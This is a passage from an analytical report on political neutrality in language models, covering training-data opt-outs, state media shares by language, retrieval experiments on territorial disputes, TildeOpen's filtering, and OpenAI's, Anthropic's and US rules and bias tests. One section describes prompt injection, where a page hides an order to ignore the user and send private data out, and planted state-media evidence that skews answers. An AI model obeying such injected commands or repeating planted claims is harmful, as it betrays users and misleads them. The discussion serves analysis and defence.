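Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers' opt-outs, and evidence from robots.txt files supports this explanation. *Is Misinformation More Open?* reports that 4.8% of reputable news sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler in September 2023. The figure rose to 33% by January 2024 and 48% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose only from 1% to 3%. The steepest increase among reputable sites came just before the controlled share jumped in early 2024. Most of these sites aren't state media, but at least one large public broadcaster also blocked the crawler. According to Computing's *BBC to explore generative AI in journalism*, the BBC blocked both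 OpenAI and Common Crawl because it thought unauthorised scraping didn't serve the public interest, and it wanted to negotiate with technology companies instead.

The robots.txt figures somewhat exaggerate the difference between reputable and misinformation sites, because some sites block a crawler even when their robots.txt file allows it. In May 2025, 42% of reputable sites and 3% of misinformation sites disallowed Anthropic's ClaudeBot in that file. But when the researchers requested pages under ClaudeBot's name, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused the requests.

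Withdrawal may also be changing the mix of news that remains in training data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that outlets with a strong record on facts supplied 0.46% of FineWeb's text in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025. The share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The researchers don't claim that blocking caused either change.

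A site's owner may not have chosen to block AI crawlers. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German national domains. Default settings at website platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but no more than 20% in each of the other three countries. Many of the sites on these platforms are online shops, so this probably has little effect on news. But one company can withdraw thousands of sites from AI crawls by changing a setting, and a government that wanted a similar result would have to persuade only that company.

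Lawenda also found that lists of sites taken from Common Crawl miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs, because a site that blocks the crawler never gets onto the list. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, so they could see which outlets were missing from the crawl.

Opting out doesn't remove the copies that Common Crawl has already made. Over 20% of the text collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational quality, came from sites that have since blocked Common Crawl from those same pages. A developer can still train on a BBC report from 2015. The shortage is worst for recent events, where the crawl has plenty of controlled state media but very little independent state media.

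Some developers also remove pages they collected before the publishers blocked crawlers. *Apertus* (2025), on an open multilingual model, describes applying publishers' later blocks to text already in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, which removed more text in English than in other languages. This respects the publishers' wishes, but it also removes their pages from years when crawling was allowed.

Developers may not notice the effect in ordinary tests. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without the sites that had opted out and found minimal differences in performance, although models trained without those sites learned less of what they had published. A model could score just as well on general knowledge even if its training data lacked most of the independent reporting on a particular border dispute.

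### American broadcasters under the 2025 labels

Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 label to all years. This prevents relabelling from producing the trend, but it misdescribes some older pages. The United States has 15.7 million English-language state media pages, more than any other country, and 58% of them count as controlled. None of them would have counted as controlled under the labels for 2024 or earlier.

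The reason is the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and funds Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) classed it as independent from 2022 to 2024 and as state-controlled from 2025, citing reports of interference in Voice of America's editorial decisions. In one, NPR reported in January 2026 that an executive had urged editors at the Persian service not to book guests who might criticise President Trump.

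A Voice of America article from 2014 therefore counts as government-controlled because of what happened to the broadcaster in 2025. The reclassified American pages total about 9.2 million, more than the 8.3 million from Russia. With State Media Monitor's 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%. The increase is still very large, so the main finding holds, but 93% is less suitable for describing the older pages as they were when written.

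The label may also cover too many outlets. State Media Monitor now applies it only to the agency's federal broadcasters and says that the networks the agency funds, such as Radio Free Asia, need separate assessments. WorldStateMedia puts both the broadcasters and the networks under the agency's label.

The American government has also caused some withdrawal. Voice of America broadcast in 49 languages before March 2025. In October 2026 it broadcast in eight, not including English.

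### Small languages

State media make up a far larger share of the web in some small languages than in English. Li and colleagues give the first two figures in each row below, and multiplying them gives the third.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Part of that from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% | 5.2% |
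| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% | 0.1% |

The rest of the Uyghur state media pages come from outlets with no label in the dataset, not from independent ones, so the controlled share of all Uyghur pages could be anywhere from 10.4% to 17.8%. The "controlled" label also doesn't specify which government controls an outlet. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people in north-western China. Radio Free Asia, which is labelled controlled, has a Uyghur service that describes events there very differently from the Chinese government. If the count includes its pages, the controlled pages don't all support the same side.

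A high share can also be a good sign. Public broadcasters in Norway and New Zealand publish in languages that commercial outlets have less reason to use, and a language model would be worse at Māori without their text.

The low Chinese figure is an undercount because it leaves out official wording copied onto other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of that wording. The figures for other languages may be too low for the same reason.

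### Reading state media before answering

A model can also retrieve these articles after training, when it searches for sources, and opt-outs affect what it finds. In May 2025, 45% of reputable news sites disallowed the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, a much higher rate than among popular websites generally. In their retrieval experiment, Li and colleagues tested what happens when a model finds only state media.

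The questions came from BorderLines, a benchmark that Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) present in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*. They took 251 disputed territories from a list on English Wikipedia and wrote a multiple-choice question about each one, in English and in each claimant's language. One question is whether Ceuta, a Spanish-run city on the North African coast, is a territory of Spain or Morocco.

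The benchmark's correct answer is the country that Wikipedia listed as controlling the territory, and 90 territories had no single controller. The benchmark doesn't offer the answer a neutral model might give, for example that Spain governs Ceuta and Morocco claims it.

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, the system retrieved the state media articles closest to it in meaning. In one version, it searched only outlets from the country whose language the question used, so a question about Ceuta in Arabic would draw on Moroccan outlets and one in Spanish on Spanish outlets. In the other, it searched the outlets of all the claimants together. The researchers ran both versions with articles in English, written mainly for foreigners, and with articles in the countries' own languages.

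The bias score measures the shift by comparing how often a model names the controlling country in that country's language and in its rivals' languages. If the rates are 80% and 40%, the 40-point difference is 100% of the lower figure, so the score is 100%. When the system drew on one country's English-language articles at a time, Llama and Command-R both scored over 100%, meaning they were more than twice as likely to name the controlling country when asked in its language.

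In an earlier experiment, Li, Luo and colleagues gave the same four models passages from Wikipedia (*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, 2024). Command-R's bias score was 28.7% without retrieval, 12.2% with passages in the language of the question, and 5.9% with passages in several languages. Retrieval reduced the bias when the source was Wikipedia but increased it several-fold when the source was one government's English-language media.

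Accuracy followed a similar pattern. Wikipedia passages improved it in seven of eight settings, whereas state media lowered it in eight of sixteen and improved it in two. Some of this gap arises because the answer key also came from Wikipedia.

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why the English articles had the strongest effect. Governments may make a more partisan case to foreigners than to their own citizens, and models may be more easily persuaded by text in English. The experiment can't separate these. Outlets writing for foreigners may also cover territorial disputes more directly, so the system finds articles that answer the question. Researchers could test whether models are more easily persuaded by English by translating the English articles into the claimants' languages and running the experiment again. If the effect stayed the same size, the language wouldn't be the cause.

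Few real searches would return only one government's outlets. Even in Uyghur, state media of every kind supply less than a fifth of the pages. The experiment is closer to a search in a data void, such as one about a small border village that only the two governments' news agencies have written about.

### TildeOpen's answer

A developer who knows that a crawl is lopsided can try to correct it, as the Latvian company Tilde did for one language. *TildeOpen LLM*, published in March 2026, describes how the company prepared the data for an open model of 34 European languages.

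Tilde first removed blacklisted web domains in every language, including Russian outlets under European Union sanctions and the Pravda network. Its staff checked the remaining Russian text and still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda. They then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 topic clusters according to which words tend to occur together. Tilde deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

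Tilde distrusts the agreement among Russian-language pages because of Russian law. People in Russia who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can face up to 15 years in prison, and the law also restricts what anyone there may publish about LGBT people. Tilde says that writers in the model's other languages can and do express a range of views on these subjects.

The argument about suppression is convincing, but the claim about other languages needs more support. Li and colleagues attribute about 3% of Hungarian and Turkish pages and nearly 7% of Serbian pages in Latin script to controlled outlets, compared with 0.9% of Russian pages. TildeOpen covers Hungarian, Turkish and Serbian, and Tilde didn't filter any of them by topic. Russia's laws may well justify stricter treatment, since a country can have a large state broadcaster without jailing its critics. But a developer who filters one language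 should check the others by the same standard.

Tilde also cites NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network, but this adds little to its case, because blocking the network's domains doesn't require a topic filter.

The main objection is that Tilde decided which subjects Russian speakers can't be trusted to write about. Tilde says that removing banned domains is a legal obligation and not "an editorial choice". That may be right for the domains, but no law required the topic filter. The filter removes text by subject, not viewpoint, so it would tend to delete an exiled newspaper's report on the war along with the propaganda. A Russian-language forum where gay people give one another advice could disappear along with the hate speech. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* cites earlier research which found that other filters for "undesirable" content disproportionately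 removed text by and about minorities. Tilde acknowledges that it may have lost social and cultural nuance, particularly from forums.

Tilde can reply that leaving the text in would also have been an editorial decision, because it would have passed the Russian state's choices on to users. Tilde also had no unfiltered version of the web to use, since the makers of its source datasets had applied their own filters. *Web Crawler Restrictions* reaches a similar conclusion about withdrawal. It calls for developers to correct for it, and suggests adjusting how often a model sees text from different kinds of site so that the mix stays representative.

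This reply shows that Tilde had to make a choice, but not that it made the right one. After the filter, the model has much less Russian text about the war, so its Russian answers probably rely more on what it learned in Polish, Latvian, English and other languages. Those sources are freer, but they don't record what Russians would say if they could. A narrower filter could have kept Russian-language outlets based outside Russia, which can publish what the law suppresses.

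Tilde hasn't tested whether the filter worked. It didn't evaluate political bias, partly because it found no suitable benchmarks for most of its languages, and training a second full-sized model for comparison would have cost too much. A smaller test should be affordable, since Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers about China with only 6,400 articles. Tilde could train two small models, one on the filtered Russian text and one on the unfiltered, and ask both about the war, in Russian and in Latvian.

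## How OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government define neutrality

Tilde made a decision about sources when it filtered its Russian text. The largest American developers have published much more about how their models should answer than about which sources deserve trust, and the US government's rules for the models it buys also focus more on answers than on sources.

OpenAI's Model Spec has included a clause headed "Assume an objective point of view", and the company revised the whole document on 29 October 2026. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that includes a passage on even-handedness. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued guidance on it that December.

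### OpenAI's objectivity clause

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI asks for different kinds of neutrality depending on the question:

- For a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should use evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- For a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance.
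- For a topic with several significant views, it should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

One clause therefore contains three of the four meanings of neutrality: stating the evidence, taking no side, and giving views proportionate room. The fourth, equal room, appears in the examples. The model answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy gives each side one paragraph of similar length, and an answer about adopting a dog or going to a breeder does the same for the two options. That seems fair for questions about values and preferences, but graders who learn from these examples might expect the same layout for Crimea, where the clause calls for proportionate room.

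A model can't satisfy the Spec by avoiding the subject. OpenAI's section "Don't have an agenda" lists refusing to engage with controversial topics as a possible way of steering users, along with concealing relevant facts and leaving out certain viewpoints. A model may still decline to give an opinion. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it can say that it has no opinion and offer to explain the different positions.

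OpenAI makes two exceptions to balance. The model should state clearly that fundamental human rights violations such as slavery and genocide are wrong. It should also answer plainly where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". For example, it should answer yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, or whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to prevent a nuclear war.

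These examples are too easy to be much help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes the same complaint about many of the examples OpenAI added a year later, whose answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The genocide rule has the same problem. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot whether genocide is justified, but many people ask whether Israel has committed it in Gaza. A grader could treat that as a factual question and look for the best-supported answer, or as a topic with several significant views and look for proportionate coverage. The clause doesn't settle whether a model should give the answer Wales would have preferred or the one the Wikipedia editors would have preferred.

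### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped most of its detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

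If ChatGPT remembers from earlier conversations that a user lives in Moscow and supports the war, it should still give that user the same account of Crimea as it gives anyone else, unless the user asks for the Russian case. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that it wants an explicit request because defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and because an instruction makes any change visible to the person who asked for it.

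A new section, "Consider context carefully", is somewhat in tension with this default. It explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand people's intentions and preferences. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as using context where it helps without overgeneralising from it. The same memory that rightly leads a model to use metric units could wrongly lead it to write that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, so the objectivity default matters more than before.

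Mowshowitz used a document comparing the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He found the "red-line" principles unchanged. These include a promise that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI will never use system messages (instructions that the company places ahead of a conversation) to compromise objectivity on purpose. The promise is valuable because users normally can't see those messages. It doesn't cover unintended slant that the model picks up from its training data.

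Developers have more freedom outside OpenAI's own products. The October 2025 version allowed them to match the model to "preferred viewpoints", so a Russian newspaper could build an app that always describes Crimea as Russian. In ChatGPT, the model had to prevent third parties' customisation from introducing biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. The same model could therefore follow the Spec while answering differently in the newspaper's app and in ChatGPT.

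The Spec also describes a target, which OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Anthropic's even-handedness

Anthropic compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people with very different politics. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral words rather than loaded ones and avoid volunteering opinions on divisive issues. It should also be able to make the best case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that the position's supporters would recognise as their own.

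If a user asks for its opinion, Claude may acknowledge that it has one but decline to share it. OpenAI's sample answer on affirmative action says that the model has no opinions. Neither answer takes a side, but Claude's tells the user that a view may be influencing it, which helps the user judge how balanced it is.

Anthropic limits this reticence mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly even if some people won't like it, and Anthropic explicitly warns against false balance in Claude's constitution. This rule clearly covers the statement "Russia has governed Crimea since 2014". It is less clear whether Claude should write in its own voice that Russia "annexed" the peninsula. That depends on whether agreement among international lawyers counts as clear evidence,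 which the constitution leaves to Claude's judgement.

This reflects a broader difference between the documents. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of rules of action and Anthropic's constitution as emphasising character and virtue. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to specific sentences in its Spec, such as the one about proportionate attention. Anthropic's approach may work better for questions no one anticipated, but a user who thinks Claude gave the Russian claim too much room would find it harder to point to a rule that Claude broke.

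### The US purchasing rules

The executive order applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

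The truth-seeking principle comes close to requiring a model to state the evidence. The neutrality principle is mostly a rule against hidden slant. It doesn't require a model to give each side equal or proportionate space, and a vendor that disclosed an ideological position might well comply with it.

The order is itself one-sided about what counts as ideology. Its one named example of a "dogma" is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a set of ideas and programmes associated with the American left, so a vendor would reasonably worry more about a model that leaned left than one that leaned right. The order also cites as a failure a model that wouldn't accept misgendering someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Spec uses almost the same scenario, and OpenAI and the White House agree on the answer.

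Agencies enforce the principles through contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor didn't comply and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor must pay to remove the model. OMB's guidance relies mainly on documents. Agencies ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask for more, such as system prompts and bias test results.

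Officials rely on documents, so they don't have to rule on individual answers. This is probably wise, because a government with the power to rule on answers could use it directly to control the definition of neutrality. But it also means that the bias tests companies design for themselves may become the main evidence that their models are neutral.

### What gives a view weight

OpenAI is the most specific about how much weight to give each view, but it names two measures, acceptance and evidence, without saying which takes priority when they conflict or whose acceptance counts. Wikipedia's due-weight rule ignores a view's popularity outside reliable sources, but under OpenAI's wording a grader could give a medically discredited belief more room because half the country accepts it.

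Flooding also affects the two measures differently. Publishing thousands of pages makes a view look more widely accepted, but it adds no evidence if they all repeat one source. A model could discount the copies if it looked for the original source of each claim, but not if it judged acceptance by the number of pages. Either approach would arguably follow the clause.

None of the three texts contains a procedure for deciding which sources are reliable. OpenAI mentions "reliable sources" several times in its October 2025 clause and describes the aim as representing significant viewpoints from them "without imposing an editorial stance". This wording is very close to Wikipedia's policy, but Wikipedia also has public noticeboards and a record of past decisions that establish what "reliable" means. In practice, the model judges sources however its training has taught it to, though OpenAI does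 tell it to provide citations when appropriate.

The US order's instruction to acknowledge incomplete or contradictory information would help with some data voids. For the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which only Russian state media reported as captured, a model could reply that the reliable information is incomplete, but only if it recognised that the reports were unreliable. Otherwise the information would look complete and consistent, because there are plenty of pages and they all agree.

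### Whether the rules cover planted evidence

The October 2026 Spec has a new list of risks: manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. The old list was misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. Readers who know about the Pravda network might expect "third-party manipulation" to cover it.

This category seems mainly to address hostile instructions. Mowshowitz reads the change as distinguishing harmful instructions given by users and developers from those given by third parties. The usual example is prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in a web page, such as an order to ignore the user and send private data elsewhere. A model that reads the page during a task might follow the command. OpenAI's "chain of command", which ranks the parties whose instructions a model should follow, is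 a good defence against this because it gives the text of a web page no authority.

A page that falsely reports the capture of Volnoye contains no instructions, so a model can follow the chain of command perfectly, treat the page purely as information, and still repeat the claim. The phrase "third-party manipulation" is broad enough to include planted evidence, and OpenAI could extend its guidance in a few sentences. But none of the changes Newsroom America lists in its account of the release covers how a model should treat such evidence.

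An August 2026 update comes a little closer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This applies to leading questions like NewsGuard's "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" But a model still has to identify the premise as false, and if its search returns twenty pages describing the ban, the premise will look well supported.

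The October 2025 version's guidance on sending private data to outside tools also suggests that future systems may benefit from "provenance tracking", so that people can audit where information goes. OpenAI could adapt this idea to record where information came from, which would let a developer see that twenty pages about Volnoye all began with one press release.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat commands inside documents and search results as information, and should also be sceptical of material from low-quality or unreliable websites. That scepticism would help with a crude Pravda page, but much less with a Wikipedia article that cites one or with official Chinese wording on a machine manufacturer's site. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's guidance on reading web pages can help with a claim the model absorbed in training, because the model no longer has a page to evaluate.

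The US order's neutrality principle covers only judgements that developers encode intentionally, so it doesn't cover planted evidence. A model that learned a foreign government's account of a border dispute from its training data could break the order's truth-seeking principle if the account was false. If the account was only one-sided, the vendor would not have violated the order.

### How the companies test for bias

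OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias about a month apart in late 2025. OpenAI describes its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), and Anthropic released its method as open-source software.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2025 | November 2025 |
| Size | About 500 prompts on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics |
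| What varies | Five political framings of each topic | The side that the user asks the model to help |
| What the grader scores | Five kinds of bias | Even-handedness, acknowledging opposing views, refusals |
| Grader | GPT-5 Thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

OpenAI took its topics from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting and gender roles. It wrote five questions on each topic. One was neutral, and the liberal and conservative viewpoints each got a mild question and an emotionally charged one. The neutral question on immigration is what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative question is why the army isn't making the borders safer, and it includes the assertion that "our country is being invaded".

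The grader looks for these faults:

- User invalidation: dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: repeating and amplifying the user's political slant.
- Personal political expression: presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one legitimate view and neglecting others when the user hasn't asked for one side.
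- Political refusals: declining to answer a political question without a good reason.

Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, where 0 means no bias. The older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, more so on liberal questions than on conservative ones. Most of the bias took the form of personal opinions, asymmetric coverage or escalation.

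OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. That is a percentage of all responses, including the many about things like recipes and computer code, so it understates how often bias appears when people ask about politics. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, for example, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

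Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of opposite requests, such as to explain why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better and to explain why the Republican approach is better. The grader reads both answers and checks whether the model was equally willing to help and gave arguments and evidence of similar quality. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95% of the pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

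Differences of a point or two between the top models probably mean little. Anthropic chose the prompts and used its own model as the grader, though it also checked the results with GPT-5. The scores for acknowledging opposing views were much lower, at 46% for Opus 4.1 and 28% for Sonnet 4.5. These low scores may be less worrying than they look, because a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the counterarguments.

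In March 2026 OpenAI released a broader test of whether its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 requirements, an average of fewer than three per requirement. GPT-5 Thinking rated each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median rating was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

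Objectivity is only a small part of that test, and the prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests, not attempts to mislead the model. Guo and Wolfe also advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. In theory the Spec alone should be enough for the grader to judge an answer, but they found that it judged more accurately with a short note on what compliance meant for each prompt. On a contested subject, that note would have to settle a question the Spec leaves open, such as how much room the Russian claim to Crimea deserves.

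### What the tests miss

Both bias tests check whether a model treats people or requests on opposite sides the same way. A model can pass them while giving everyone the same distorted account.

Suppose careful reporting supports one account of a border clash over another by four to one. A government then publishes enough articles that the sources a model finds look evenly split. The model gives each account half of its answer, whichever side the user favours. It doesn't insult anyone, offer an opinion or refuse to answer. OpenAI's grader would probably give it a very good score, and Anthropic's would too if the model argued each side equally well on request. Both tests would miss that the less supported account gets too much space, because this happens in every answer.

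OpenAI's category of asymmetric coverage could catch a cruder distortion, such as an answer that left out Ukraine's claim to Crimea. But the grader, which is also a language model, has to detect that a legitimate view is missing. If it was trained on a similar crawl to the model it grades, it may rate the legitimacy and support of each view in the same way. Using a rival company's model as a second grader, as Anthropic did, helps only if the two companies' training data don't have the same gaps.

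Another limit is that both tests mainly cover American politics. A model could be perfectly balanced between Democrats and Republicans and still lean towards Beijing on Taiwan. OpenAI began with American English and reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. That suggests its categories are useful elsewhere, but not that a model's answers are equally neutral in every language. Neither company designed its published test to find gaps like the one Messing measured between Chinese and English answers about China.

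OpenAI's test also leaves out answers that use web search, because separate systems find and select the sources. In a current chatbot, a Pravda article or a data void would distort answers through those systems. A developer could extend the test with little extra work by asking the same questions with search turned on, adding planted pages to the results and measuring how much the answers changed. Li and colleagues did something similar with state media articles about disputed territories.

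### Why the companies test answers

The companies have good reasons to start with behaviour. OpenAI wanted to replace tests such as the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on a political map, because multiple-choice answers reveal little about how a model behaves in conversation. Users are far more likely to ask an angry question about immigration than to ask the model how strongly it agrees with a slogan. Separating bias into five faults also helps engineers see what to fix, because finding that a model escalates is more useful to them than finding that it leans left.

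Testing for equal treatment also spares a company from deciding who is right. A grader can compare two essays on healthcare without knowing which policy works better. To test whether a model gives each view its due weight, the company would have to estimate how much support each view has, and critics could attack that estimate as biased. Anthropic noted when it published its test that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

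OpenAI describes its Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the behaviour the company wants and not how the company produces it. This is sensible, since training methods change often and a public document shouldn't have to change with them. OpenAI also says that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product. But outsiders can move the source baseline in two places, the choice of training data, which is part of the implementation, and the choice of search results, which is part of the product. Both fall largely outside the document that defines objectivity.

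### China's requirement

China regulates the content of answers directly. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. They also must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. A chatbot offered to the public in China could break the law by giving proportionate space to each view of Taiwan's status. The American order also favours some ideas, but it applies only to government purchases, and vendors can sell other models to everyone else.

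Chinese rules also cover sources, which the American texts mostly don't address. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers should sample each source before using it and reject it if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, which includes material that violates core socialist values. A developer that follows the standard will remove many pages that censorship hasn't already removed, including pages published abroad.

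The same standard discourages developers from relying on refusals. They must test their models on at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the second set. This limit may help explain the shift from refusals to state-aligned answers that Yang and colleagues found in Qwen models.

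## Language models as judges and writers of neutral text

OpenAI and Anthropic both use language models to grade answers for political bias, which works only if the grader can recognise neutral writing. Researchers can test this ability with Wikipedia's records, because its editors have spent more than two decades correcting one another's sentences and noting their reasons.

### Spotting a biased sentence

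In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. They first posted the study in 2024, and its scores are out of date because the models they tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium) are now several generations old. Other researchers have since run similar tests on newer models.

The test sentences came from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which other researchers had built from edits between 2004 and 2019. Each entry pairs a sentence that an editor considered non-neutral with that editor's rewrite. Ashkinaze and colleagues took 300 sentences, half originals and half rewrites, and asked each model to label every one "biased" or "neutral". Their prompts used either a minimal definition of neutrality, Wikipedia's guidelines, or those guidelines with extra notes on biased language. They tested each prompt with and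 without ten labelled examples.

The best combination of model and prompt correctly classified sentences as biased or neutral about 64% of the time. The average was 58%, and guessing would have scored 50%. Adding the policy text made no significant difference for any model. GPT-3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased when it had no examples, Mistral Medium called too many of the same sentences neutral, and GPT-4's mistakes were evenly split between the two.

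The models seemed to rely heavily on loaded words to judge neutrality. They usually caught sentences with words like "brilliant", but they also wrongly flagged one that reported that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4's output described the sentence as stating an opinion as a fact, although it attributed the opinion to the advertisement, as Wikipedia's policy requires. A grader that made this mistake would also penalise an answer for reporting that Russian media describe Crimea as having "rejoined" Russia.

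Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right, because the test treats one editor's decision as the correct answer and editors make mistakes. In one pair from the corpus, the original sentence said a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, and the editor changed this to "treats", which is a stronger claim. A model that called the edited version biased would be marked wrong. The task is also hard for people. In an earlier study, crowdworkers identified the biased word in a sentence only 37% of the time.

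### Rewriting it

GPT-4 did better when the researchers asked it to fix 200 biased sentences. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but those made up only 37% of all the words it removed. It added or removed about 14 words per sentence, compared with about 4 for the editors, and it added more than it deleted. In one case the editor deleted only "unfortunately", while GPT-4 rewrote much of the sentence. Telling it to change only what was necessary reduced the extra changes but didn't eliminate them.

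The researchers then showed pairs of rewrites to 147 Americans recruited online, without saying who had written which. The participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. They represented Wikipedia's readers, and no panel of Wikipedia editors rated the rewrites. GPT-4 had also tidied the grammar and style, so some participants may have mistaken better writing for neutrality. AI companies run the same risk when they pay people to grade answers.

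GPT-4's version was sometimes better than the editor's. In one rewrite of the herbal clinic text, it wrote "claims to treat", which at least doesn't assert that the treatment works. But a Wikipedia editor would have to check every added word against a source, so a rewrite that readers prefer could still create more work than it saves.

### Whether the policy text helps

*Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia* (Ahamed, Wang and Matthews, 2026), a Clarkson University study, reports a similar test of three Claude models, two from late 2025 and one, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. The test used 400 sentences from the same corpus and four prompts, each more detailed than the last. The table gives the share of sentences each model labelled correctly.

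| Prompt | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 58.0% | 63.0% | 51.8% |
| With a policy summary | 56.0% | 65.0% | 67.8% |
| With explanations too | 56.5% | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| With examples too | 60.0% | 63.5% | 67.0% |

With the bare instruction, Sonnet 4.5 called 378 of the 400 sentences neutral, so it was hardly detecting bias. It improved by 17 points when given the policy and explanations. The policy text made no significant difference for Haiku 4.5.

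The policy may not have produced Sonnet's improvement. All three longer prompts also told the model to act as an expert Wikipedia editor and to count even slight violations as biased. Sonnet had called nearly everything neutral, so the instruction about slight violations could account for much of its gain. The other two models also flagged far more sentences with the longer prompts, and more of their flags were wrong. Ahamed and colleagues could separate these effects by adding only the sentence about slight violations to the bare prompt.

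Some examples in the longest prompt also fit badly with Wikipedia's policy. One gives "indicates climate change" as the neutral version of "proves that climate change is real", although under the policy editors should not make settled facts look doubtful. Another replaces "claims to cure cancer" with "is used to treat cancer", which no longer shows that the claim is disputed. A company that wrote its own examples for graders could easily make similar mistakes.

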